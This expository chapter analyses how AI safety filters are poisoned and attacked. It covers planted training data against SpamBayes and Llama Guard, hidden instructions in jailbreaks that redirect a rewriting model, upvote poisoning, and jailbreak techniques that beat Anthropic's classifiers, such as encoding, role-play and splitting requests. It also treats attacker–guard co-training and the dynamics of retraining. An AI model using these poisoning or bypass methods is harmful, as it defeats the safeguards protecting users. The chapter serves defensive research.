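Attackers can also poison a filter by planting data in its training set to make the next filter worse. Unlike evasion, which has to get a message past the current filter, poisoning can work even if the current filter blocks every planted message. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) measured how much planted mail it takes to ruin SpamBayes, a spam filter that then had over 700,000 downloads.

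### How planted spam changes the word scores

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words toward a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail into a score for the whole message. By default, it classifies messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

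In the experiment, an organization regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attackers can write the text of their messages but not the headers, and the organization correctly labels all of these messages as spam. But the messages contain a great many words that also occur in legitimate mail, so the next filter treats those words as signs of spam.

This example, which leaves out the default value, shows why a few messages are enough. Suppose the training data contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. One word appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, and a rarer word appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Both words score 0.09. If the attackers add 101 spam messages containing both words, the common word's score rises to 0.23 and the rare word's score rises to 0.83.

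Nelson and colleagues added 101 planted messages to 10,000 real ones, of which half were spam. The planted messages used a word list drawn from internet discussion groups. Although they made up only 1% of the mail, they caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. When planted mail made up 2% of messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a cap on message length would have forced the attackers to send many more messages.

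A second attack was meant to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attackers sent 300 messages containing words they expected to find in that email to a mailbox of 5,000 messages. When they guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its decision on 60% of the 20 targets tested.

### Testing a message before learning from it

The main defense Nelson and colleagues proposed measures how each message would affect the filter. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It does this with five random samples and rejects the new message if adding it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

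This defense caught all the planted messages of the first kind and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each planted message reduced the number of legitimate messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The small training set makes the damage visible, because one message in 21 has far more influence than one in 10,000.

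The defense could not recognize the messages aimed at a single future email, because that email had not arrived yet and the attack didn't necessarily worsen the filter's results on the 50 test messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tried recalculating the cutoffs after each retraining, since planted words raise the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attackers had planted only 1% of the messages.

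### Blocking harmless users or letting harm through

The SpamBayes attackers wanted the filter to block legitimate mail. This can indirectly let spam through, because users may switch off a filter that hides their mail. Attackers can also try to make the filter more lenient. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammer groups that reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four such large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

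People also report harmless content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. If an operator retrains a guard model on user feedback, such false reports could tighten the filter, and false complaints about wrongful blocks could loosen it.

Coordinated users don't always mean harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on how groups could change their data to get underrepresented musicians heard on streaming services or to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. Security researchers whose harmless questions keep getting blocked might organize similarly, and a defense that rejected all coordinated feedback would also reject theirs.

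### Why the convergence results no longer apply

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that traffic depends only on the deployed filter. This can hold for evasion, where the attacker needs to get past that filter. But a poisoner wants to influence the next filter, so the traffic they send also depends on how the operator will retrain. If two operators deploy identical filters but only one retrains on its logs, poisoners have a reason to target only that one, and the two filters can face different traffic.

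Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, model an attacker who watches the filter learn. At each step there is a fixed chance that the attacker chooses the next training example z, and the filter then changes by an update rule F:

next θ = F(θ, z)

The attacker faces a planning problem because each planted example leads to a new filter with new opportunities. The attacker's best plan is to choose each example based only on the current filter. The data therefore seem to follow a distribution map again, though one that also depends on F. If the operator strengthens a penalty to bring ρ below 1, attackers may plant different data, which changes the sensitivity ε and therefore ρ. The sensitivity may even be infinite, since a tiny change in the filter could make attackers switch from one kind of planted data to another.

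Retraining can still converge when attackers poison the training data, but to a bad filter. If they plant the same data in every round, it acts like the outside traffic in *Partially Performative Prediction*. Retraining then converges more easily, but the planted data partly determines the resulting filter.

Attackers who vary their data can keep a filter away from its stable point, and a constant attack can move that point. Suppose planted data adds 2 percentage points at every retraining in the one-number loop, which settles at blocking 20% of borderline prompts without an attack. The filter then settles at 24% if b = 0.5, and at 40% if b = 0.9 and the loop would otherwise still settle at 20%. Collecting more traffic doesn't help if the planted share stays the same.

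*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) proves that a limited form of convergence can survive an attacker who corrupts a fixed share of the data in any way. The proof applies to systems that learn from rewards and change their environment by acting. The method limits the influence of extreme data and converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of the corrupted share. Cutting that share from 4% to 1% would therefore halve the guaranteed error. The result doesn't directly cover filters.

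Bose and colleagues calculate upper limits on the damage when attackers control 1% to 5% of the data, and the attacks they tried stayed below those limits. However, the calculations cover only linear classifiers, and the method has not yet been extended to deep networks.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) uses the Stackelberg game to describe the attacker's advantage. It shows that a decision-maker who only reacts can let the people it judges become the leader. This can benefit both sides in some ordinary learning problems, but a poisoner wants the filter to fail and so shares no such interest with the operator.

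### Planting data in a guard model

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a retraining method called Rapid Response. When a jailbreak gets past the filter, a language model writes variants of it, and the operator trains the filter on them. The researchers hid instructions in some jailbreaks so that the model would write examples of the attacker's choosing instead. As in the SpamBayes experiment, the attacker could influence only the examples labeled harmful.

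The filter was Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Its new training data was 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. Because each jailbreak produced about three variants, 18 planted jailbreaks supplied 1% of the data.

In one set of attacks, the generated examples were harmless questions on a chosen subject, which the filter learned to treat as harmful. It then blocked 98% of harmless test questions on professional law. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked 78% on average, compared with about 5% on other subjects. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none. An operator who looked only at the overall rate of wrongful blocks could easily miss such a narrow failure.

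The other attacks made the filter miss harmful prompts. The generated examples resembled harmless conversations from which the attacker had removed a particular topic or style. The filter learned to associate that topic or style with safety, probably because it now appeared only in data labeled safe. When planted examples made up 1% of the data, the filter missed 73% to 96% of plainly harmful requests that included one of three such topics or styles. For one of the three, an unpoisoned filter missed 6%.

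SpamBayes shows a weak version of the same effect. In the word-score illustration, a word that the attackers leave out of their 101 messages becomes slightly less suspicious, falling from 0.091 to 0.089, because it now appears in a smaller share of spam. A neural network can apparently learn much more from such an absence.

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs also seems to scale differently for SpamBayes and language models. SpamBayes scores depend on the share of messages containing each word, so an attacker would need about ten times as many planted messages to cause the same damage at an organization with ten times as much mail. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that for language models the number needed hardly grows with the size of the dataset.

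*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a chat model trained on users' upvotes and downvotes. The simulated attacker had only an ordinary account and upvoted false answers. With 200 planted examples among 2,000, the model chose a false claim over a true one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. In a test with fake financial news, even 100 planted examples among 10,000 honest ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

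The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers than when it answered multiple-choice questions. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were planted, only 16% of the written answers contained the false claim, although the model adopted an insecure programming habit more readily. A guard model chooses between labels, so the multiple-choice result may be more relevant to it, but Hillel and colleagues did not test one.

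### What each defense costs in time

Huang and colleagues tested two defenses that take little time. A detector that inspected each jailbreak before the rewriting step missed 10.3% of the planted ones and flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 jailbreaks instead of 18. Replacing the rewriting model with one trained to ignore hidden instructions cut the share of law questions wrongly blocked from 98% to zero. But the researchers used fixed attacks and expect attackers who adapt to the defenses to do better.

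Other defenses take more time or leave different gaps.

| Defense | Cost in speed | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training examples | Minutes to hours per update | Planted examples that look genuine |
| Limit on examples per user | Slower learning from the best reporters | Data planted from many accounts |
| Test of each example's effect | Several small training runs per example | Damage to prompts missing from the test |
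| Trusted test set | One test run per update | Failures on topics the set lacks |
| Trial beside the previous version | Often days per update | Slow change over many updates |
| Rollback | No delay before release, but later improvements are lost | Any damage before someone notices |

Human confirmation works only if people check the right data. Sangfor's team confirms each threat before an update, but the jailbreaks submitted in the attack by Huang and colleagues were real. The generated examples would have looked odd because they were harmless prompts labeled harmful. If 60 of 3,000 generated examples were planted, a reviewer who read 150 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading those 150 would take 25 minutes at ten seconds each.

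Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Such a limit adds no delay by itself, but with a limit of one jailbreak per account, the attack on Llama Guard would need only 18 accounts. It would also restrict a security researcher who reports dozens of genuine jailbreaks.

He also recommends testing every new classifier on a trusted set of attacks and normal content before release. If such a set had 1,000 harmless prompts and only five concerned law, a filter that blocked all five would add just half a percentage point to the overall rate of wrongful blocks. A trial on live traffic, where the new version runs beside the old one without blocking anything, would cover more topics. The operator should also compare the new version with a much older trusted one to catch slow poisoning.

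An operator can also delay all learning on purpose. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study people who accept a worse result now to mislead the learner and gain later. Suppose such a person values each round at a fraction g of the one before, and the learner waits D rounds before using any data. If the most anyone can gain in a round is 1, the largest sacrifice worth making is

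g^D/(1 − g)

A delay of 5 rounds brings this below 0.1 for g = 0.5, but g = 0.9 requires 44 rounds. At one round a day, deterring the more patient attacker would leave every new jailbreak working for over six weeks.

Rollback avoids these delays, but the operator has to know which version was the last good one. Further training may not repair the poisoned filter. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a learned backdoor from a deployed language model. The operator must also delete the planted examples, or the next retraining will bring the problem back. A system like Sangfor's trains every version from the same base model, so one training run of about six hours on the cleaned data could then replace the poisoned filter and keep the other updates. This is possible only if the operator has recorded where each training example came from.

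## Anthropic's classifiers and the speed of response to new jailbreaks

Most defenses against poisoning slow retraining, but operators also have a reason to retrain quickly, because a new jailbreak keeps working until they block it. How fast attackers adapt partly determines whether quick retraining eventually leaves them with nothing to try or only makes both sides move faster.

### Learning a jailbreak from one example

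*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defenses within hours of their release. It proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly, instead of trying to build a filter that withstands them all.

The researchers tested the idea on six kinds of attack, such as requests written in a cipher and conversations that gradually turn harmful. The operator saw only a few successful examples of each. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per attack to write variants that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. In the method that worked best, they trained the guard model Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They then set the filter's cutoff to keep its refusal rate about the same as before.

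Training the filter on one example of each attack, along with variants of it, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples instead, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so it may have done well partly because it learned what WildChat prompts look like. A company whose users write differently from WildChat's might see more harmless prompts refused.

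The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, including one that replaced the original cipher with a different one. Nobody probed the retrained filter to design a new attack against it, so the experiment shows only what happens in the first round of the loop. It also assumes that the operator can recognize a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out. Recognizing one is the labeling problem that AdaptiveGuard left unsolved.

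Even with perfect recognition, an attacker has to succeed before the filter can learn. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to misuse that requires many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could cause great harm. They also warn that attackers who know about the method could exploit it, as Huang and colleagues later did by planting jailbreaks.

### Classifiers built from written rules

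Anthropic can train its classifiers on an attack before anyone has used it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a list of rules for which content to allow and which to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model writes prompts and answers for each category of content, and the researchers translate them, rephrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

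In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten. But the prototype classifier refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have deployed it.

Compared with the model without classifiers, a second version raised the share of traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the test prompts used techniques absent from the training data, but none came from an attacker who was adapting to this version.

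Anthropic then invited the public to attack its classifiers from February 3 to 10, 2025, and did not change them during that week. The challenge therefore measures how long a fixed filter resists attack. 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly any question in the area. The most successful methods included encoding the text, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which gave them an advantage over real attackers, who would have to follow the instructions to find out.

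*Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across an innocent-looking text and have the main model reassemble it. They could also get answers in coded language that a classifier couldn't understand without seeing the prompt. The new classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, and later versions save computation by running a lightweight check first. The table compares the paper's four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

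| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, prompt and answer checked separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Answer read together with prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check added | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is harder to judge from so few successes. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and an illustrative calculation gives a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

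The paper compares the production version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. But the old design, as rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new design, perhaps the training data or the cutoffs.

### Where the new training data comes from

Unlike the filter in the theory, Anthropic's published classifiers mostly do not train on traffic that their own decisions have shaped. In 2025 their harmless examples came from contractors and other existing datasets, and the company avoided using live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* still lists training data that better represents live traffic as a future improvement. The researchers did measure refusals on live traffic by running the production version in the background for a month without letting it block anything, so traffic can still influence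 the next filter indirectly.

Bounty programs are another source of training data. The researchers tested some of their classifiers only on conversations from participants whose attempts had never been used in training, which implies that other participants' attempts had been. Participants respond to the current filter, so retraining on their attempts forms a real feedback loop, but it involves a small group with unusual incentives.

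The 2025 bounty shows how much those incentives matter. Sharma and colleagues report that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded harmful questions into nearly harmless ones that still earned points, and others elicited answers so long that they were bound to include some of the expected details. A filter retrained on these attempts would adapt partly to what earned points. It would also learn nothing about harmless users who reword a blocked prompt or give up, because the program included no such users.

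The theorems on repeated retraining therefore apply only loosely to Anthropic's classifiers, as they do to Sangfor's. If successive versions of the classifiers stopped changing, it might be because the rules had stopped changing, even while attackers kept finding new jailbreaks.

### From a report to a new filter

Fable 5 is one of the few models with a public record of how long an update took. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after learning of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access on July 1 with the new classifier, 19 days after the order.

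Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours once its team begins work on a threat, but this is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 19 days, which included a review with the government and Amazon. Anthropic has not said how much of that time went into training. Nobody could use the model in the meantime, so the episode does not show how attackers respond while a patch is under way.

People also disagree about how urgent the fix was. The think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

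Loosening the filters took longer. At launch, Anthropic described them as stricter than ideal and promised to refine them. It introduced the looser biology classifier on August 7, 59 days after release. Two updates are too few to establish a pattern, but an operator that tightens within weeks and loosens after months will tend to have a filter that is too strict most of the time.

None of these announcements gives a regular schedule for updates. Anthropic plans to respond to each jailbreak according to its severity. Its draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers can obtain it. For the most severe class, the company says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It sets no deadlines for the other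 classes. The draft also allows a higher rating when a jailbreak has no near-term fix, so Anthropic evidently does not expect to be able to patch every jailbreak quickly.

A fast response also depends on someone reporting the jailbreak. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and anyone may submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic doesn't pay for these submissions, and that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

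Slow reporting can cancel out much of the benefit of fast training. Suppose a jailbreak circulates for a week before anyone reports it. Cutting the update time from 24 hours to 16 then shortens the time the jailbreak works from 8 days to about 7.7. Getting the report two days earlier would save six times as much time.

### The slower side leads

In the spam games, the filter's designer was the leader because spammers saw the filter before responding. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic and colleagues show that when both sides keep adapting, their relative speed determines who leads. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best way past it, and the designer leads. If the company instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's success that week depends on how the filter adapts to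 the new emails. The spammer does best by anticipating that reaction, and so becomes the leader.

The result assumes that one side adapts much more slowly than the other and that the slower side learns from experience. In the paper, the slow designer gets the benefit of leading by deploying slightly altered filters, giving people time to adapt to each, and moving toward whatever works better. An operator who refits the filter to its logs once a month does none of this, so being slow is not enough to get that benefit.

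Leading is not always an advantage for the designer. One of the paper's examples has people who can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise a predicted score. If they shift by m and the model then retrains, their gain is proportional to

m/(1 + m²)

because larger shifts make the retrained model rely less on those features. The gain peaks at m = 1, so people who anticipate retraining stop there. If the designer leads instead, they shift by the full 2 units. With a true weight of 1, letting the people lead raises their gain from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers the designer's avoidable loss from 0.4 to 0.25. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, too, neither side does worse when the people lead, even if only those who deserve a low score change their features. That case is closer to jailbreaks.

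### Daily and monthly updates

The cutoff illustration from the spam chapter shows how faster updates could help a guard model. In it, attackers can lower a prompt's score by at most 0.2, and retraining moves the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and back to 0.50. Suppose one side updates daily and the other every 30 days, each responding to what it last saw. The first two rows of the table average the results over a four-month cycle.

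| Who updates when | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter monthly, attackers daily | 14.5% | 15% | 0.88 |
| Filter daily, attackers monthly | 0.5% | 15% | 0.18 |
| Filter daily, attackers monthly and planning for retraining | 8% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Filter fixed at a cutoff of 0.35 | 0% | 30% | 0.30 |

Faster retraining helps a great deal in the second row, because each new disguise works for one day instead of 29. But the cutoff still cycles through the same four values, and the filter blocks just as many prompts from harmless users as before.

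In the third row, the attackers lead. They disguise just under 8% of the harmful prompts and spread them evenly over scores from 0.3 to 0.5. At every score, the harm from wrongful blocks would slightly outweigh the benefit of blocking the disguised prompts. Retraining therefore leaves the cutoff at 0.50 every day. The loop has settled, but the filter lets these prompts through permanently. Unlike the designer in the regression example, this operator would do better to lead, with a fixed cutoff of 0.35.

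The attackers' plan requires them to leave the other 92% of harmful prompts undisguised. A small group that kept its technique secret might manage this. Users of a public forum probably could not, because each of them gains by using the disguise before the filter learns to detect it.

Daily retraining is fast against attackers who spread new techniques through a forum over weeks, but slow against a program that tries thousands of variants in an hour. Against such a program, the operator has to plan for the attacker's response in advance. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict, and they work somewhat like the fixed cutoff of 0.35. Retraining on logs with few attacks could loosen them, just as it loosened that cutoff.

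The red-teaming results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* do not show new jailbreaks taking longer and longer to find, as they should if patching were wearing attackers down. Four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions under the old design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only such jailbreak of the next design took 100. Serious jailbreaks of the third system took 33 hours on average, and the only one found in the production version took 30. The comparison is rough because the bounties and questions changed between tests, and only the first two figures are limited to jailbreaks that answered all eight questions. A fairer test would give each new version to equally skilled attackers, with the same questions and rewards, and record how long they took.

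## DARWIN, where attacker and filter both learn

Unlike Anthropic's bounty programs, a simulation can hold test conditions constant and save every version of both attacker and filter. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automated attacker, DARWIN-Attack, and a guard model, DARWIN-Guard, and updates the two in turn.

### How the two sides take turns

The attacker has a pool of strategies for disguising a request and a table of preferences for what to try after a given strategy fails. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200. New ones come from public sources, from combining and altering old ones, and from analyzing failed attempts. A strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from those already there and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small language model used as a test target.

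Write A_t for the attacker and θ_t for the filter in round t. Each round then has two updates:

A_(t+1) = A_t plus new strategies, with preferences adjusted to the latest results

θ_(t+1) = argmin over θ of the loss on the prompts that A_(t+1) writes against θ_t

The second update looks like ordinary retraining, except that the traffic now depends on the attacker as well as the filter. In practice, the filter takes only a small step toward the minimum. It starts from its previous weights and trains once on 500 examples: 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the undisguised originals of all 250. Unlike Sangfor's SESG, which retrains on its old data, DARWIN-Guard keeps what it learned about old attacks only in its weights.

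Each disguised prompt keeps the label of the original prompt, and a separate language model discards any whose meaning has changed. The simulation thus avoids the labeling problem that operators face with real traffic.

### Results after 20 rounds

The filter started from Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model. Over 20 rounds, the average share of harmful prompts it caught on nine public benchmarks rose from 84.7% to 95.0%. To find out how much the learning attacker contributed, Qi and colleagues trained four other versions on the same number of examples.

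| Attacker used in training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| None (starting filter) | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of prompts from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fixed attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Fixed attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing attacker whose strategies ignore the filter's responses | 91.7% |
| Growing attacker that learns from the filter | 95.0% |

A fixed attacker that used 200 strategies to write new prompts against each version of the filter produced about three-quarters of the improvement. But the attacker had already evolved those strategies before it was fixed.

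DARWIN also tests the filter on 100 harmful requests disguised with 30 attack strategies that were kept out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the filter saved when the pool had 50 strategies, and 26% of the time against the final filter. When the pool was fixed at 50 strategies, they succeeded 49% of the time against the final filter. Some of what the filter learned therefore carries over to unfamiliar disguises, although nobody adapted these test prompts to the filter.

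Finally, DARWIN tested every saved attacker against every saved filter. Later filters were more resistant to earlier attackers, but attackers also improved against earlier filters. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies got 84% of requests past the filter from the 50-strategy stage. New attacks were still exposing weaknesses, so the loop doesn't appear to have converged.

The final filter allowed nearly all ordinary questions but still blocked 20% of harmless prompts in one test of sensitive topics. A filter trained without the disguised harmless prompts blocked 41% in that test, along with 18.5% of everyday questions about physical objects. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which also co-trains an attacker with a separate guard model, cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%. It also found that when the harmless training prompts were too plain, the filter refused more harmless prompts as it learned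 to catch more of the harmful ones.

### A model that attacks itself

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the main model instead of a separate filter. One language model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request as the attacker to make it harder to judge, then answers the rewritten version as the defender. Another model judges the result. The attacker wins if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request.

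At a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof relies on the scoring, in which a harmful answer scores below zero and a refusal scores exactly zero. The defender can always score zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score can't be below zero. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could push the score below zero by sending only that prompt. The attacker would gain by changing strategy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

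This guarantee covers only harm that the judge recognizes, and only if training reaches the equilibrium. In the experiments, successful attacks remained common after self-play. One attack that plans over several turns succeeded against the largest model 66% of the time, down from 76% before self-play. The success rate of a simpler attack fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

Self-play kept the attacker from relying on a single tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks also did worse on unfamiliar ones than the self-play model. It gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the prompts in one collection of disguised harmful prompts, compared with 37.2% for the self-play model.

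### Two attack forms and one filter

When attackers also learn, the same filter can receive different traffic each time it is deployed, including attacks that did not exist the first time.

This can turn retraining into a game of matching pennies. In this example, attacks take two forms, A and B, and the filter can cover only one at a time. Each round, the operator retrains the filter on the previous round's attacks, while attackers choose the form that the previous round's filter did not cover.

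| Round | Filter covers | Attackers use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | blocked |
| 2 | A | B | gets through |
| 3 | B | B | blocked |
| 4 | B | A | gets through |

Round 5 repeats round 1. The filter that covers A blocks everything in round 1 and nothing in round 2, although it has not changed. Over a full cycle, each side chooses each form half the time. These averages are the game's only equilibrium, because an attacker facing a filter that covers A or B at random gains nothing by preferring either form. The average is a stable mixture of the kind Farina and Perdomo construct, but the deployed filter keeps switching between A and B.

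*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that gradual learners can also cycle. In its model, each side continuously adjusts toward whatever would have worked best so far, with a penalty that discourages it from committing to one choice. If one side's loss is the other's gain, and both use all their options at some equilibrium, then from almost any starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Each side's average regret, which is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight, still shrinks in proportion to 1/t. An operator therefore can't tell from low regret whether the filter is settling.

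To see why, let x be the filter's chance of covering A minus ½, and y the attackers' chance of using A minus ½. The filter blocks an attack with probability

½ + 2xy

The filter therefore raises x in proportion to y, and attackers lower y in proportion to x. If both adjust continuously, x² + y² stays constant, so (x, y) moves in a circle around the equilibrium at zero.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also find that play converges if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. For instance, if the filter could cover both forms without a tradeoff, it would do so. DARWIN is closer to this case than to matching pennies, since its later filters resist older attacks better. Its loop seems to continue because new attacks keep arriving, not because the filter has to give up old defenses to learn new ones.

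### What it takes for play to settle

Real updates come in steps, which can make cycles grow. Suppose that in each round the filter adds y/2 to x while attackers subtract x/2 from y. If the filter starts by covering A 70% of the time and attackers use A half the time, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 12% a round.

*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes two methods, extra-gradient and optimistic gradient descent, that make play itself converge. In the extra-gradient method, each side works out where the other's ordinary step would lead and responds to that position instead of the current one. The table applies this method to the illustration.

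| Who looks ahead | Distance from the equilibrium | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 … | growing swings |
| Only the filter | 0.20, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.23 … | cycles between 0.18 and 0.23 |
| Both sides | 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15 … | settles |

If only the operator looks ahead, they can stop the swings from growing but cannot end them. In a simulation, the researchers also control the attacker and can make both sides look ahead, but real jailbreakers have no reason to help the filter settle.

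The same caution applies to the penalty in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), which co-trains a prompt generator and a guardrail classifier and proves that they converge to a Nash equilibrium if the penalty has the right strength. A developer can apply that penalty to its own prompt generator, but it can't apply it to the public.

Whether the two sides settle also depends on what each can see. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) study players who learn only their own results. They measure the gap between the players' strategies and an equilibrium by how much the two sides could still gain by changing strategy. After t rounds, this gap can shrink like t^(−1/2) for strategies averaged over all rounds, but they prove that no method can guarantee better than t^(−1/4) for the strategies actually in use. Ignoring constants, reducing the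 gap to 0.1 takes 100 rounds for the averaged strategies and guaranteeing it takes at least 10,000 for the actual ones. Learning is difficult because, as the opponent approaches its equilibrium mix, all of a player's options start to give nearly the same result, so each round reveals little about which is better.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that actual play can also reach the t^(−1/2) rate if both players see each other's choices. The number of updates the method needs grows only like log t, so it might suit an operator who rarely releases a new filter and can read attackers' logged prompts. But attackers usually see only whether a prompt passed, and the guarantee requires both sides to follow the method.

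### A stable filter or an attacker without ideas

When a simulated contest levels off, the filter may have become hard to beat, the attacker may have stopped finding anything new, or both sides may still be changing while the average stays the same.

*FORK* (2026) is an example of this last case. It trains a guardrail against an attacker that reads each refusal before trying again, and updates each side four times. The guardrail improves mostly in the early rounds, after which average attack success stays between 32.7% and 37.5%. But each new attacker does better against the guardrail it trained against, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. These gains amount to only about one to three of the 65 test cases, which also came from the training data. Still, they suggest that the plateau is not a point where neither side can improve.

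Other co-training experiments measured the diversity of attacks directly. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), diversity first rose by up to 14%, then fell to about half its original level by the 24th update. It fell almost as far against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues found that self-play kept attacks diverse, so the findings conflict on whether co-training prevents the loss of diversity or only delays it. The two studies used different measures of diversity, which may explain some of the conflict.

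*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three co-training runs in which the median attack success rate rose from 4.2% in the first three updates to 40.1% in the last three, even as attack diversity fell. The attacker apparently concentrated on the methods that worked. If the filter then learned to block those few methods, attack success would drop and the filter would look robust, even though it had barely trained against any others.

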